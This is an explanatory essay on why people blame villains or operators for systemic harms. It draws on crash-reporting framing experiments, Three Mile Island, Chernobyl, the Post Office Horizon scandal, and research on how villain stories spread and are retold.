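It is hard to campaign against an accident because there is nobody to stop, punish or make pay for the damage. People who want action therefore try to present a harm as more deliberate, while the people they accuse try to present it as accidental, or at least inadvertent. Statistics can help the accusers. Once a city knows that about five people a year die on a road, critics can portray officials who leave it unchanged as villains who knowingly accepted the deaths.

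The types are not always easy to apply. In 2018, Hawaii sent out a false missile alert. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it. A public administration textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges lists the case under mechanical causes, but nobody intended the panic, so inadvertence seems a better fit. The choice between blaming a person and blaming a system also arises after industrial accidents.

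Most systemic harms would count as inadvertence. The drivers on Sugiyama's ring, for example, steer on purpose but don't want a jam. Stone also discussed explanations that involve whole systems, but thought they were of little use in politics because they offer no single point of control and nobody to take responsibility. If she was right, campaigners have a reason to look for a villain even when they understand the system. She did not test whether the public responds as campaigners hope.

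### Close-ups and wide shots

Shanto Iyengar, another political scientist, tested a related question with television news. He called a report episodic if it covered a particular event or person, and thematic if it covered the wider background. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares the two to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens. An episodic report on poverty might follow one family that can't pay its rent, while a thematic one might cover wages and welfare cuts.

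The experiments are best known from Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). In *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, he had people from Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. The distinction matters because someone can blame a driver for a death and still want the city to build a crossing.

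According to Springer and Harwood (2023), people who saw thematic coverage of poverty blamed factors such as failed government programmes and the state of the economy, while those who saw episodic coverage, which focuses on individuals, were more likely to blame the poor. Focusing on individuals here turned blame on the people who were suffering, so it doesn't necessarily produce a villain. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, wrote that television relies systematically on episodic reports and so hides the connection between national problems and political leaders' actions.

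Episodic and thematic reports also contain different facts. A viewer who learns that a factory closure put 2,000 people out of work has good reason to shift blame to the economy, however the report is framed.

Later results have been less clear. Springer and Harwood say that earlier research only "somewhat" supports the prediction that thematic messages make people less willing to cut welfare programmes. Simmons (2019) tested reports of a police shooting. The episodic version described the officer's excellent record, and the thematic version described racial differences between the police department and the community. Simmons expected the episodic version to reduce blame because it presented the officer as admirable. The results for framing were inconclusive, but people's race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed.

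### One crash, three reports

Experiments with written reports of a single road crash are easier to interpret, because researchers can change a few words and leave most of the story alone. Kelcie Ralph, Tara Goddard and their colleagues first examined 200 American news articles about drivers hitting pedestrians and cyclists. Streetsblog's *Six ways the media is still blaming the victim* (2019) reports that 35 per cent of the sentences they analysed implied that the crash happened on its own. Of the sentences that named what or who hit the victim, 81 per cent named the car rather than the driver.

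The team then gave 999 people one of three versions of a crash report, according to Jalopnik's *Words Apparently Matter When It Comes To Car Crashes*. The first resembled ordinary coverage and focused on the pedestrian. The second focused on the driver. For example, "A car jumped the curb" became "A driver drove over the curb" (Nira, 2020, *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*). The third was similar to the second but added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths on a road with fast traffic and few streetlights.

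Readers of the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more than readers of the pedestrian-focused version did. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, reports that blame moved from the pedestrian to features of the road when context was added. Jalopnik reports that changes to infrastructure were supported by 85.3 per cent of readers of the pedestrian-focused version, 85.2 per cent of readers of the driver-focused version and 93.4 per cent of those who also read the context. Changing the focus therefore altered whom people blamed but had almost no effect on support for a safer road. Support was about eight points higher among those who read the context, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance if the three groups were of about equal size.

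Even in the first comparison, the versions differed in information as well as emphasis. The pedestrian-focused version mentioned that the man was wearing dark clothing, which is a reason to think he was hard for the driver to see.

### The German repeat

Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany in *Language Matters* (2025), with 1,537 people chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out the dark clothing. The first version had the headline "Pedestrian hit by car – dead", and the second "Driver hits pedestrian – dead". The third added that cars had killed five pedestrians in the city that year, that there was no crossing at the site and that drivers there often broke the speed limit.

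Participants divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and "other". They also chose suitable penalties, assuming a court had sentenced the driver, and said which safety measures they would support.

| | Usual wording | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of responsibility: driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Average share: pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
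| Average share: other | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support a "safe walking" campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Prefer a rebuilt street with less parking | 76.1% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Changing the wording moved about 4.5 points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The effect is small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but unlikely to be due to chance. The figures are average shares of blame, although a press release, the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Use of Agent-focused Language in Collision Reporting Boosts Support for Road Safety* (2025), describes the change as a fall in the proportion of readers who blamed the pedestrian.

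The third version had a much larger effect, but it differed from the second in more than context. It omitted a statement that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian. The pedestrian was also crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, instead of being in the road for unknown reasons. These changes removed an excuse for the driver and a hint that the pedestrian was at fault, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the facts about the road.

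von Schneidemesser and Caviola write in their abstract that context increased support for structural measures. But their own tests found no significant difference between the versions for either street design or rebuilding. The percentages do rise, and a rough calculation from them puts the 5.7-point increase for street design close to the usual threshold, so a small effect is quite possible. The groups also differed politically. Supporters of the far-right AfD made up 27 per cent of those who read the driver-focused version and 19 per cent of those who read the version with context, which could account for some of the rise. The clearer changes were more support for police checks and less for teaching pedestrians to cross safely.

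### How far wording moves blame and policy

In both countries, changing the wording and focus shifted some blame but had little or no detectable effect on whether people wanted a different road. When articles added facts, blame shifted more and, at least in the American experiment, support for changing the road was higher. Support had little room to grow because most people already favoured the safer option. Each participant read only one article, answered straight away and did not have to give up a parking space. Years of similar reports might have a larger effect, or readers might stop noticing the wording.

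The experiments also don't show that people blame individuals less once they learn about the setting. German readers who had the context did think more about the road. Among readers who gave some responsibility to "other" factors, 65 per cent of those who read the usual wording mentioned things such as weather or darkness, compared with 26 per cent of those who had the context, who mentioned infrastructure more often. But readers who had the context also blamed the driver more, perhaps because they had read that drivers often speed there. The shares of responsibility had to add up to 100, so less blame for the pedestrian meant more for something else. The question about penalties had no such limit, and almost half of the readers who had the context wanted to take away the driver's licence.

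## Why is the person at the controls blamed when a system fails?

German readers who learned that a road was dangerous still blamed the driver. Investigators often likewise blame operators, the people at the controls when a system fails, such as pilots and control-room engineers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that most industries he studied attributed 60 to 80 per cent of their accidents to operator error. He thought much of this blame was misplaced, and his main example was Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

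### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

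A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, which was losing water even as steam pushed water up into the tank that regulated its pressure. The operators saw the level in this tank rising and had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut the flow from the pumps, and about half the core melted.

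Perrow blamed two features of the plant. It had complex interactions, meaning that its parts could affect one another in ways the designers hadn't planned and the operators couldn't see. It also had tight coupling, meaning that one event followed another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department can usually wait to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly simple.

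Perrow expected small failures in a system with both features to combine occasionally into what he called a system accident. He considered such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, although they are rare. Extra safety devices can't remove the risk, since each one adds parts that may interact with the others (the relief valve was itself a safety device). He also thought nobody could organise such a plant well, because operators need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

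The replacement test supports Perrow's defence of the operators. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and a different crew had also cut the emergency water. That reactor suffered no serious damage because it was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes.

Davis-Besse is also a problem for Perrow's theory. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues that operators might make this mistake again, but nobody passed clear instructions on to Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that poor management therefore explains the accident better than complexity does. The presidential commission on the accident had called the operators' actions the major factor in making it serious, but said that poor training, unclear procedures, the control-room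 design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents had contributed to those actions.

### Can organisations run such systems safely?

Perrow's best-known critics are Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who in the 1980s began studying "high-reliability organisations" such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. The carriers land jets on a short moving deck with very few serious accidents. The researchers found that crews did combine strict control with improvisation. Officers gave the orders in routine work, but in an emergency decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

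A good record is strong evidence for an organisation that does something thousands of times a year, but weaker evidence where accidents would be rare anyway. Suppose a nuclear plant has gone 20 years without a serious accident. We can ask how high its annual risk p could be if there were still a 5 per cent chance of such a record:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

So even after 20 years without an accident at one plant, we can't be very confident that the risk is below 14 per cent a year. Scott Sagan added to the doubts in 1993 with a history of near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons, which also had a good safety record.

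Perrow's theory is hard to test too. He gave no precise measure of complexity or coupling, and a supporter can explain a long run without accidents by saying system accidents are rare. Other writers have stretched the theory to cover even newsroom mistakes, as in Nieman Reports. The high-reliability studies show that good organisation can make dangerous work much safer, but they don't refute the weaker claim that some risk remains whoever is at the controls.

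### How the official account of Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move back into the core. Each rod had a graphite section below it, which displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the power rose further as cooling water turned to steam. The reactor exploded within seconds.

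Valery Legasov, a Soviet chemist, presented his government's account in Vienna that August, and an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and INSAG-1 acknowledged weaknesses in the design but held that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned them into a disaster.

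The group revised its account in IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, giving much more weight to the reactor's design, especially the control rods. Engineers had noticed the rods' effect at another RBMK plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it or properly explained the danger to operators. Some of the supposed violations also turned out not to be violations. For example, Soviet experts had said the rules forbade running the reactor for long at such low power, but there was no such rule. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes INSAG-7 as attributing the accident to a "deficient safety culture" at the plant and throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

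INSAG-7 still treated human error as a major element and judged some of the operators' critical actions very poor, though people sometimes describe it as clearing them. According to the IAEA's summary, the group stood by INSAG-1's general conclusions about the causes.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, thought even this was unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International he argued that the cooling pumps had worked properly right up to the power surge, so their failure could not have caused it. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* also blames the reactor's shortcomings, and adds that its designers had departed from safety rules already in force. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident, and the plant has a reputation to protect, so neither is neutral. But the Soviet government wasn't neutral in 1986 either, since it had other RBMK reactors to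 keep running. It later modified their control rods and fuel, which suggests that its engineers didn't think improving the operators' conduct would be enough.

### Dyatlov on television

HBO's miniseries *Chernobyl* (2019) portrays Dyatlov as a bully who forces frightened subordinates to run the test. The Objective Standard notes that after the explosion he keeps sending workers towards the open reactor and passes on a reading from a radiation meter that has reached the top of its scale.

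The journalist Masha Gessen criticised the series in The New Yorker for misunderstanding how Soviet power worked and for making Dyatlov its villain. Gessen objected that scientists in the series openly defy officials, and that characters obey because they fear being shot, decades after such executions had stopped being part of Soviet life. Most Soviet citizens did as they were told without any such threat, but a system that runs on ordinary obedience is harder to dramatise than one man bullying his staff in a control room.

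Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Chernobyl* (2019) defends the HBO series' portrayal of Dyatlov. In the first scene, set in a Moscow kitchen two years after the accident (Moskvitin, *HBO's 'Chernobyl'*, 2019), Legasov warns that Dyatlov is too convenient a scapegoat. In the last episode, Legasov tells a court that Soviet reactors had graphite-tipped rods because they were cheaper. Viewers therefore hear about the system before they meet Dyatlov and again after they have watched him for hours.

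The defence describes the script fairly, but it doesn't account for the hero. TheArticle notes that Legasov's courtroom speech was invented. The real Legasov had given the Vienna meeting the account that stressed the operators' violations. New England Skeptical Society (2019) interprets official lying as the main villain, but agrees with Gessen that scientists who speak truth to power undercut that message. Gulf News' *How HBO's Chernobyl gets the nuclear disaster right* (2019) replies that much of the series is made up but that this doesn't really matter. It may well matter to someone who wants to know why operators had dangerous reactors and poor instructions. We would need a survey of viewers to learn whom they blamed, because critics can only describe what the series contains.

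### The Post Office and its sub-postmasters

The British Post Office mistook faults in its accounting software for theft. From 1999 it introduced the Horizon software from Fujitsu in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches, most of them self-employed, found that money seemed to be missing. The Post Office demanded that they repay it, and it prosecuted many of them itself. Courts convicted them of theft, fraud or false accounting. Some had committed false accounting only by signing accounts that they couldn't make balance.

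The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports the public inquiry's findings that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, 10 of whom attempted it, and that more than 13 others may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

A rough calculation shows how the Post Office could go so wrong. Suppose that one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals in a given year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one honest branch in 200. These numbers are only illustrative. If we ignore innocent mistakes at the counter,

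P(theft given shortfall) ≈ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.005) ≈ 0.17

Five out of six people with a shortfall would then be innocent. But anyone who assumes that the software never fails must set the 0.005 to zero, which makes theft certain. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Each court also saw only one defendant. The replacement test would have revealed far more if applied across all the branches, where hundreds of unconnected people reported the same kind of trouble.

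The public took little notice for years. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported on the sub-postmasters in 2009, and a High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs. An inquiry was set up in September 2020 and began its hearings on the human impact in February 2022 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). In January 2024, the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the sub-postmaster Alan Bates's long campaign. More than a million people signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, a former Post Office chief executive, of an honour, and she gave it up. Within days the government promised a law to quash the convictions, and Parliament passed it that May.

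The drama is the obvious explanation for this surge, since the main facts had been public for years. But its villains may not have been the reason for its effect, because it also had a likeable hero, showed ordinary people losing their homes and reputations, and drew millions of viewers on consecutive nights.

The scandal also had real culprits. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, as saying that several senior people knew of bugs in Horizon but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." The software faults may have had no culprit, but people were responsible for bringing prosecutions while hiding doubts about the evidence. A full account also has to look beyond those individuals, and the topics listed in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) include institutional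 culture and government oversight.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in automated systems where an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator," as the blog Memex 1.1 quotes Elish. The blog's examples are the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

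Cases like these can't show how common the pattern is, because people notice them when the blame looks unfair. Awad and Levine (2020) and their colleagues looked for it in five experiments. Participants read about a car with two drivers, one human and one machine, that hit and killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, they blamed the human more. The table gives the estimated difference on a 100-point scale:

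| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Repeat of study 4 with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In study 1, participants gave the machine 68 points when it shared control with another machine. When it behaved the same way but shared control with a human, they gave it only 57 as main driver and 53 as second driver. Awad and Levine warn that the public may therefore underreact to faults in automated cars. But in study 5, the best guide to public opinion, the gap was only 2.6 points. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is so small that it gives little reason to expect juries to let manufacturers off.

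Other experiments conflict on whether people blame the human or the machine more. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), argues that people blame drivers even for crashes that the drivers can't reasonably avoid. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) reports the opposite result from a team led by Peng Liu, also for cars that need a human supervisor. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed a machine that was driving alone more than a human who made the same mistakes. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, studied humans and machines acting independently, and in its first two experiments people blamed both equally for breaking the rules. So people don't always blame the human more, and may do so mainly when they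 think a person was there to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Why the operator is a convenient culprit

The operator is usually close to the failure in place and time. A reporter can describe a pilot pulling back on the controls much more easily than a training decision made ten years earlier. However, being the last to act doesn't seem to be enough to draw more blame. In Awad and Levine's experiments, the second driver had the last chance to save the pedestrian, but participants didn't consistently blame that driver more than the first.

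Hindsight makes the operator's mistake look obvious. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. They found that people who knew an act had ended badly thought harm had been more likely, and so judged the act more negligent. We know the valve at Three Mile Island was open, but the operators saw an unlit lamp and a rising water level. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, goes further and calls human error a judgement made in hindsight. This is too strong as a general rule, since an operator can recognise some errors immediately.

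Companies and governments may also save money by blaming operators. Awad and Levine note that until the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because the law held drivers at fault. Only later did new laws require manufacturers to design cars that protect people in a crash.

Retraining or dismissing an operator is also cheaper than rebuilding a plant. In experiments on responses to accidents, people who first completed the sentence "if only…" tended to name something a person could have done differently. Many then chose a remedy aimed at people, even when such remedies didn't otherwise appeal to them.

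News reports can reinforce the tendency to blame the operator by naming one cause in the headline. When a Polish air force plane crashed near Smolensk in 2010 and killed 96 people, including Poland's president, some headlines gave crew error as the cause. Communication Currents (2012) lists poor weather as a contributing factor. But the crew had ignored warnings that they were too close to the ground, so the headlines were incomplete rather than false.

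Professional investigators sometimes look beyond the operator for causes. In major reports from 1996 to 2004, America's National Transportation Safety Board cited simple crew errors less often than its critics supposed. Perrow's figure of 60 to 80 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to the best modern investigations.

### When the operator, or the boss, is at fault

Blaming the system can let negligent people escape blame. If a safety culture extends from the control room to the ministry, everyone in it can say that it shaped what they did. Post Office executives could say that they relied on lawyers, engineers and an institution that had always trusted its computers. This might explain why they believed in Horizon at first, but not why anyone who knew about the bugs kept vouching for its data.

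Safety specialists have their own version of the replacement test, the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s. They apply it to the operator's act rather than to the harm. If a comparable person would probably have done the same, punishing the operator will do little to prevent a repeat. If not, the operator may deserve blame even though the system was also at fault.

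The Uber crash shows why the driver's conduct and the conditions she worked in can both matter. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Most people would lose concentration supervising a car that usually drove itself, but another ordinary driver might not have put on a show. Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

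## Do stories with villains spread further?

Millions of people watched ITV's drama about the sub-postmasters, but one success can't show whether villains help a story spread. In *Virality*, Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) studied this using 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. Like Propp, they describe a story by the roles of its characters, but they use three roles (hero, villain and victim) instead of seven. They used large language models to find the characters and label each one as a hero, villain, victim or neutral.

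"Congress votes on a carbon tax today" would be a neutral tweet, while "Congress is robbing poor families with its carbon tax" casts Congress as a villain and poor families as victims. A VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study describes real tweets that cast China and India as villains. In these tweets, people often argue that American climate policy costs American citizens too much and is useless because emissions in those countries keep growing.

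Gehring and Grigoletto used retweets to measure how far tweets spread. Tweets with a hero got 56 per cent more retweets than similar neutral tweets, and tweets with a villain got 152 per cent more, or about two and a half times as many. Tweets that combined a villain with another role were also retweeted especially often.

Gehring and Grigoletto adjusted for the characteristics of each tweet's author, because people with many followers may also tweet about villains more often. They also adjusted for the tweet's language, for how emotional it was, and for when it was posted, so that a burst of interest in the climate would not look like an effect of villains. Tweets with villains still spread further after these adjustments.

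Even with these adjustments, the tweet data are observational. A tweet with a villain may report a scandal that would have spread however anyone described it.

The villain role is also broader than this report's definition of a villain. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) sets out another scheme for coding climate stories, in which "climate change" or "industry emissions" can be the villain, though neither can intend harm. Gehring and Grigoletto evidently included some non-human characters too, since they report that human characters made tweets spread further. The 152 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure only the effect of people who intend harm.

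Evidence from other political topics is similar. Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025), in *Blameocracy*, studied 4.2 million tweets by members of the US Congress between 2012 and 2023. They counted a tweet as blame if it linked something a political actor had done, or might do, to a bad outcome, again whether or not the actor wanted that outcome. About 16 per cent of the tweets assigned blame, and these got nearly four times as many retweets as the others.

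### What retweets measure

Both studies cover American politics on one platform, where users may be unusually keen to attack their opponents. We can't assume that stories with villains have the same advantage in a Japanese newspaper or a conversation at work.

A retweet also shows only that somebody passed a message on. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) argue in *The Psychology of Virality* that widely shared content is often not widely liked, which they call the paradox of virality. People also sometimes keep quiet about stories they favour. Levi, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) found in *Narratives of Migration and Political Polarization* that people in a representative German sample of 1,226 avoided publicly endorsing anti-migration narratives, especially if they were on the left or in the centre.

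Retweet counts also don't show who received the message. A tweet that 1,000 climate activists pass to one another may reach nobody who disagrees with them. *Spread of tweets in climate discussions* therefore separates tweets that spread among activists or among sceptics from those that cross between the two groups. Gehring and Grigoletto's main result could come largely from people sharing tweets about villains with others who already disliked those villains.

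### Spreading, remembering and persuading

A story can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. Gehring and Grigoletto separately tested how stories affect readers, in three preregistered online experiments with 3,000 participants in total. The experiments used some of the combinations of character and role that were most common and spread furthest on Twitter.

Reading a single story changed what participants believed about its character and how they acted towards that character when given a choice, but it did not change their support for particular policies. Participants remembered characters and their roles better when the story included them, but they did not remember the facts any better.

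We can combine the results on spread and persuasion in a rough formula:

total effect = number of people reached × average change in each person

If adding a villain makes a story reach two and a half times as many people, and each reader is affected as much as before, the story's total effect is also two and a half times as large. But if the average change in support for a policy is zero, reaching more people doesn't increase support. An experiment that shows people a story once can't rule out that they would respond differently after seeing the same villain every day for a year.

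Rewording the crash reports likewise shifted blame more than it changed support for a safer road. Bilotta and colleagues did find political effects, but on support for politicians rather than policies. In a survey with 92,211 responses, support for a member of Congress rose by 1 percentage point in the week after days when all of that member's tweets assigned blame. The rise faded within two weeks. When the share of blame in a politician's tweets for the month was one standard deviation higher, small donations also rose, by about 2.6 per cent in a county with average Twitter use. These gains give campaigners a reason to name a culprit even if the public learns nothing about the cause.

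The public may well learn little from politicians' causal claims about the economy. Bilotta and colleagues also used an AI-assisted procedure to compare such claims in tweets with standard economic reasoning. About 10 per cent were supported as stated, and few were simply unsupported. Roughly 90 per cent needed qualifications that the tweet left out, and claims that assigned blame needed them more often than claims that gave credit. When a harm is systemic, those qualifications may be most of the explanation.

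### Retelling a story down a chain

People usually share tweets in their original words, but when they retell a story, they choose what to keep. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads or hears some material and passes it on from memory to the next, who does the same. The researchers then see what has survived. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method before the Second World War with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually changed to fit their own culture. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews later work of this kind.

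*A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, 2006) compared gossip, defined as information about intense relationships between other people, with equivalent material about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. Participants passed on more of the gossip, and did so more accurately. A second experiment got the same result after controlling for how well each text held together as a story. It also included ordinary social interactions, which participants passed on just as well as the gossip.

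The advantage came from showing people dealing with one another, and it required neither scandal nor a villain. Material about one person's behaviour did worse, so having a person in the text was not enough. This might even favour some accounts of systemic harm. A bank run consists of people reacting to other people, and a storyteller could describe two neighbours who see each other in the queue and each decide to stay. It would be harder to tell such a story about a slow change in a computer's accuracy.

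Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The Sky Is Falling*, tested whether bad news survives better than good news. They had 92 chains of four people pass along a story with clearly positive, clearly negative and ambiguous events. According to Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling*, participants generally passed on negative events more often than positive ones, and interpreted the ambiguous events more and more negatively as the story went down the chain.

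The ambiguous events may matter more for how stories acquire villains. Suppose a story mentions that a bank's manager cleared his desk the night before the bank failed. He may only have been moving offices, but if each reteller makes the detail a little more suspicious, he could become the culprit after a few retellings. Bebbington and colleagues' result suggests how this could happen, but it is about how negative an event seems, not whether anyone seems to have intended it.

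### The villain, or what comes with a villain?

A story with a villain usually also has social content, bad events, strong emotion and a simple explanation. Any of these could help it spread.

Bad events alone don't explain sharing well. *What makes online content viral?* (2012) analysed all the New York Times articles published over three months and found that readers shared positive articles more than negative ones. This doesn't contradict the result from the chains, because deciding which events to keep in a story is different from deciding whether to share an article. Bilotta and colleagues also found that negative tweets that didn't link a political action to an outcome did not bring the gains in donations and voting intentions that blame did, so negative tone alone doesn't explain those gains.

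There is better evidence that emotion affects how far a story spreads. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* found that newspaper articles spread further if they made readers feel awe, anger or anxiety, and less if they made readers sad. This held after adjusting for how surprising, interesting and useful the articles were, and how prominently the newspaper had featured them. Experiments in the same paper confirmed that emotions can cause sharing, and that the effect depends mainly on how strongly they rouse people.

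Anger is the closest of these to moral outrage, which a villain is likely to provoke. Gehring and Grigoletto adjusted for the emotionality of tweets and still found a large advantage for villains. But a calmly worded sentence, such as "The company had known about the leak for ten years," can make people furious. So adjusting for emotional language doesn't fully control for readers' emotions, and outrage could still account for much of the 152 per cent.

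None of these studies isolates the effect of simplicity. According to VoxEU, many of the tweets that blamed China or India were simple, so simplicity and villains often appeared together. But adding a hero or a victim makes a story less simple, and tweets that combined a villain with another role still did especially well. Having few characters is therefore unlikely to fully explain why villain stories spread, although a tweet with three characters can still give a very simple account of what caused the harm.

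Gehring and Grigoletto have the most direct evidence on villains, because they compared roles and tried to hold other features constant. But none of these studies compares someone who meant harm with an impersonal cause of the same harm. Human and non-human characters appeared in tweets about different things. Bilotta and colleagues excluded natural events such as pandemics from the causes a tweet could blame, so they couldn't compare a politician with a virus. Mesoudi and colleagues varied how social the material was, and Bebbington and colleagues varied whether the events were good or bad.

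A transmission chain would be a good way to make the missing comparison. Half the chains could start with the story of the man who diverted the river and half with the story of the 200 farms, with the same damage in both. If villains help a story survive, people at the end of the chains about the man should mention the damage more often. The researchers could also check whether people had turned the farms into a conspiracy as they retold the story.

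### Passing on a risk with no culprit

One chain experiment did use a danger that nobody intends. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people discuss triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles with different views of it, then discussed it freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

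Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and only three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breast-feeding in another. Personal anecdotes were not significantly more likely to survive than facts about side effects. This is some evidence against a general advantage for human-interest material, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

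Warnings lasted longer than reassurance. On the curves that the researchers fitted to their data, about 24 per cent of the negative statements were left by the tenth position, compared with 11 per cent of the positive ones. Listeners adjusted their own judgements too, roughly according to

new judgement = old judgement + 0.45 × (negative share of what they heard − old judgement)

Here 0 means the chemical is not dangerous at all and 1 means it is extremely dangerous. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative, leaving out neutral statements, would move to about 0.64. People who were more worried then tended to pass on a more alarming version, though this link was weak (a correlation of 0.25).

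So a warning can survive retelling, and even grow, without a villain. But these participants already tended to think that chemicals in food and cosmetics were dangerous, averaging about 0.65 on the same scale. In the researchers' computer simulations, retelling pushed a message towards whatever the group believed at the start. Among people who began unworried, a message with as many warnings as reassurances became more reassuring as it was passed along.

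## Does a threat without an enemy fail to alarm people?

The people who discussed triclosan passed on warnings about a chemical that nobody was using against them. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people are slow to worry about such dangers. In *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006), an essay for the Los Angeles Times, he argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks:

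- Intention. People are preoccupied with what other people want and plan. So they worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which by his figures kills 250,000 to 500,000. Global warming, he joked, "lacks a mustache".
- Moral offence. Disgust and outrage move people to act, but although every society has moral rules about food and sex, none has one about the chemistry of the atmosphere.
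- Nearness in time. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but their ability to act on distant dangers is newer and less reliable.
- Suddenness. People accept gradual changes that they would reject if they happened overnight. Gilbert's example is the growth of traffic in Los Angeles.

The essay appeared on 2 July. James Hughes soon posted it to a mailing list about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). On 5 July Tyler Emerson forwarded it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technologies.

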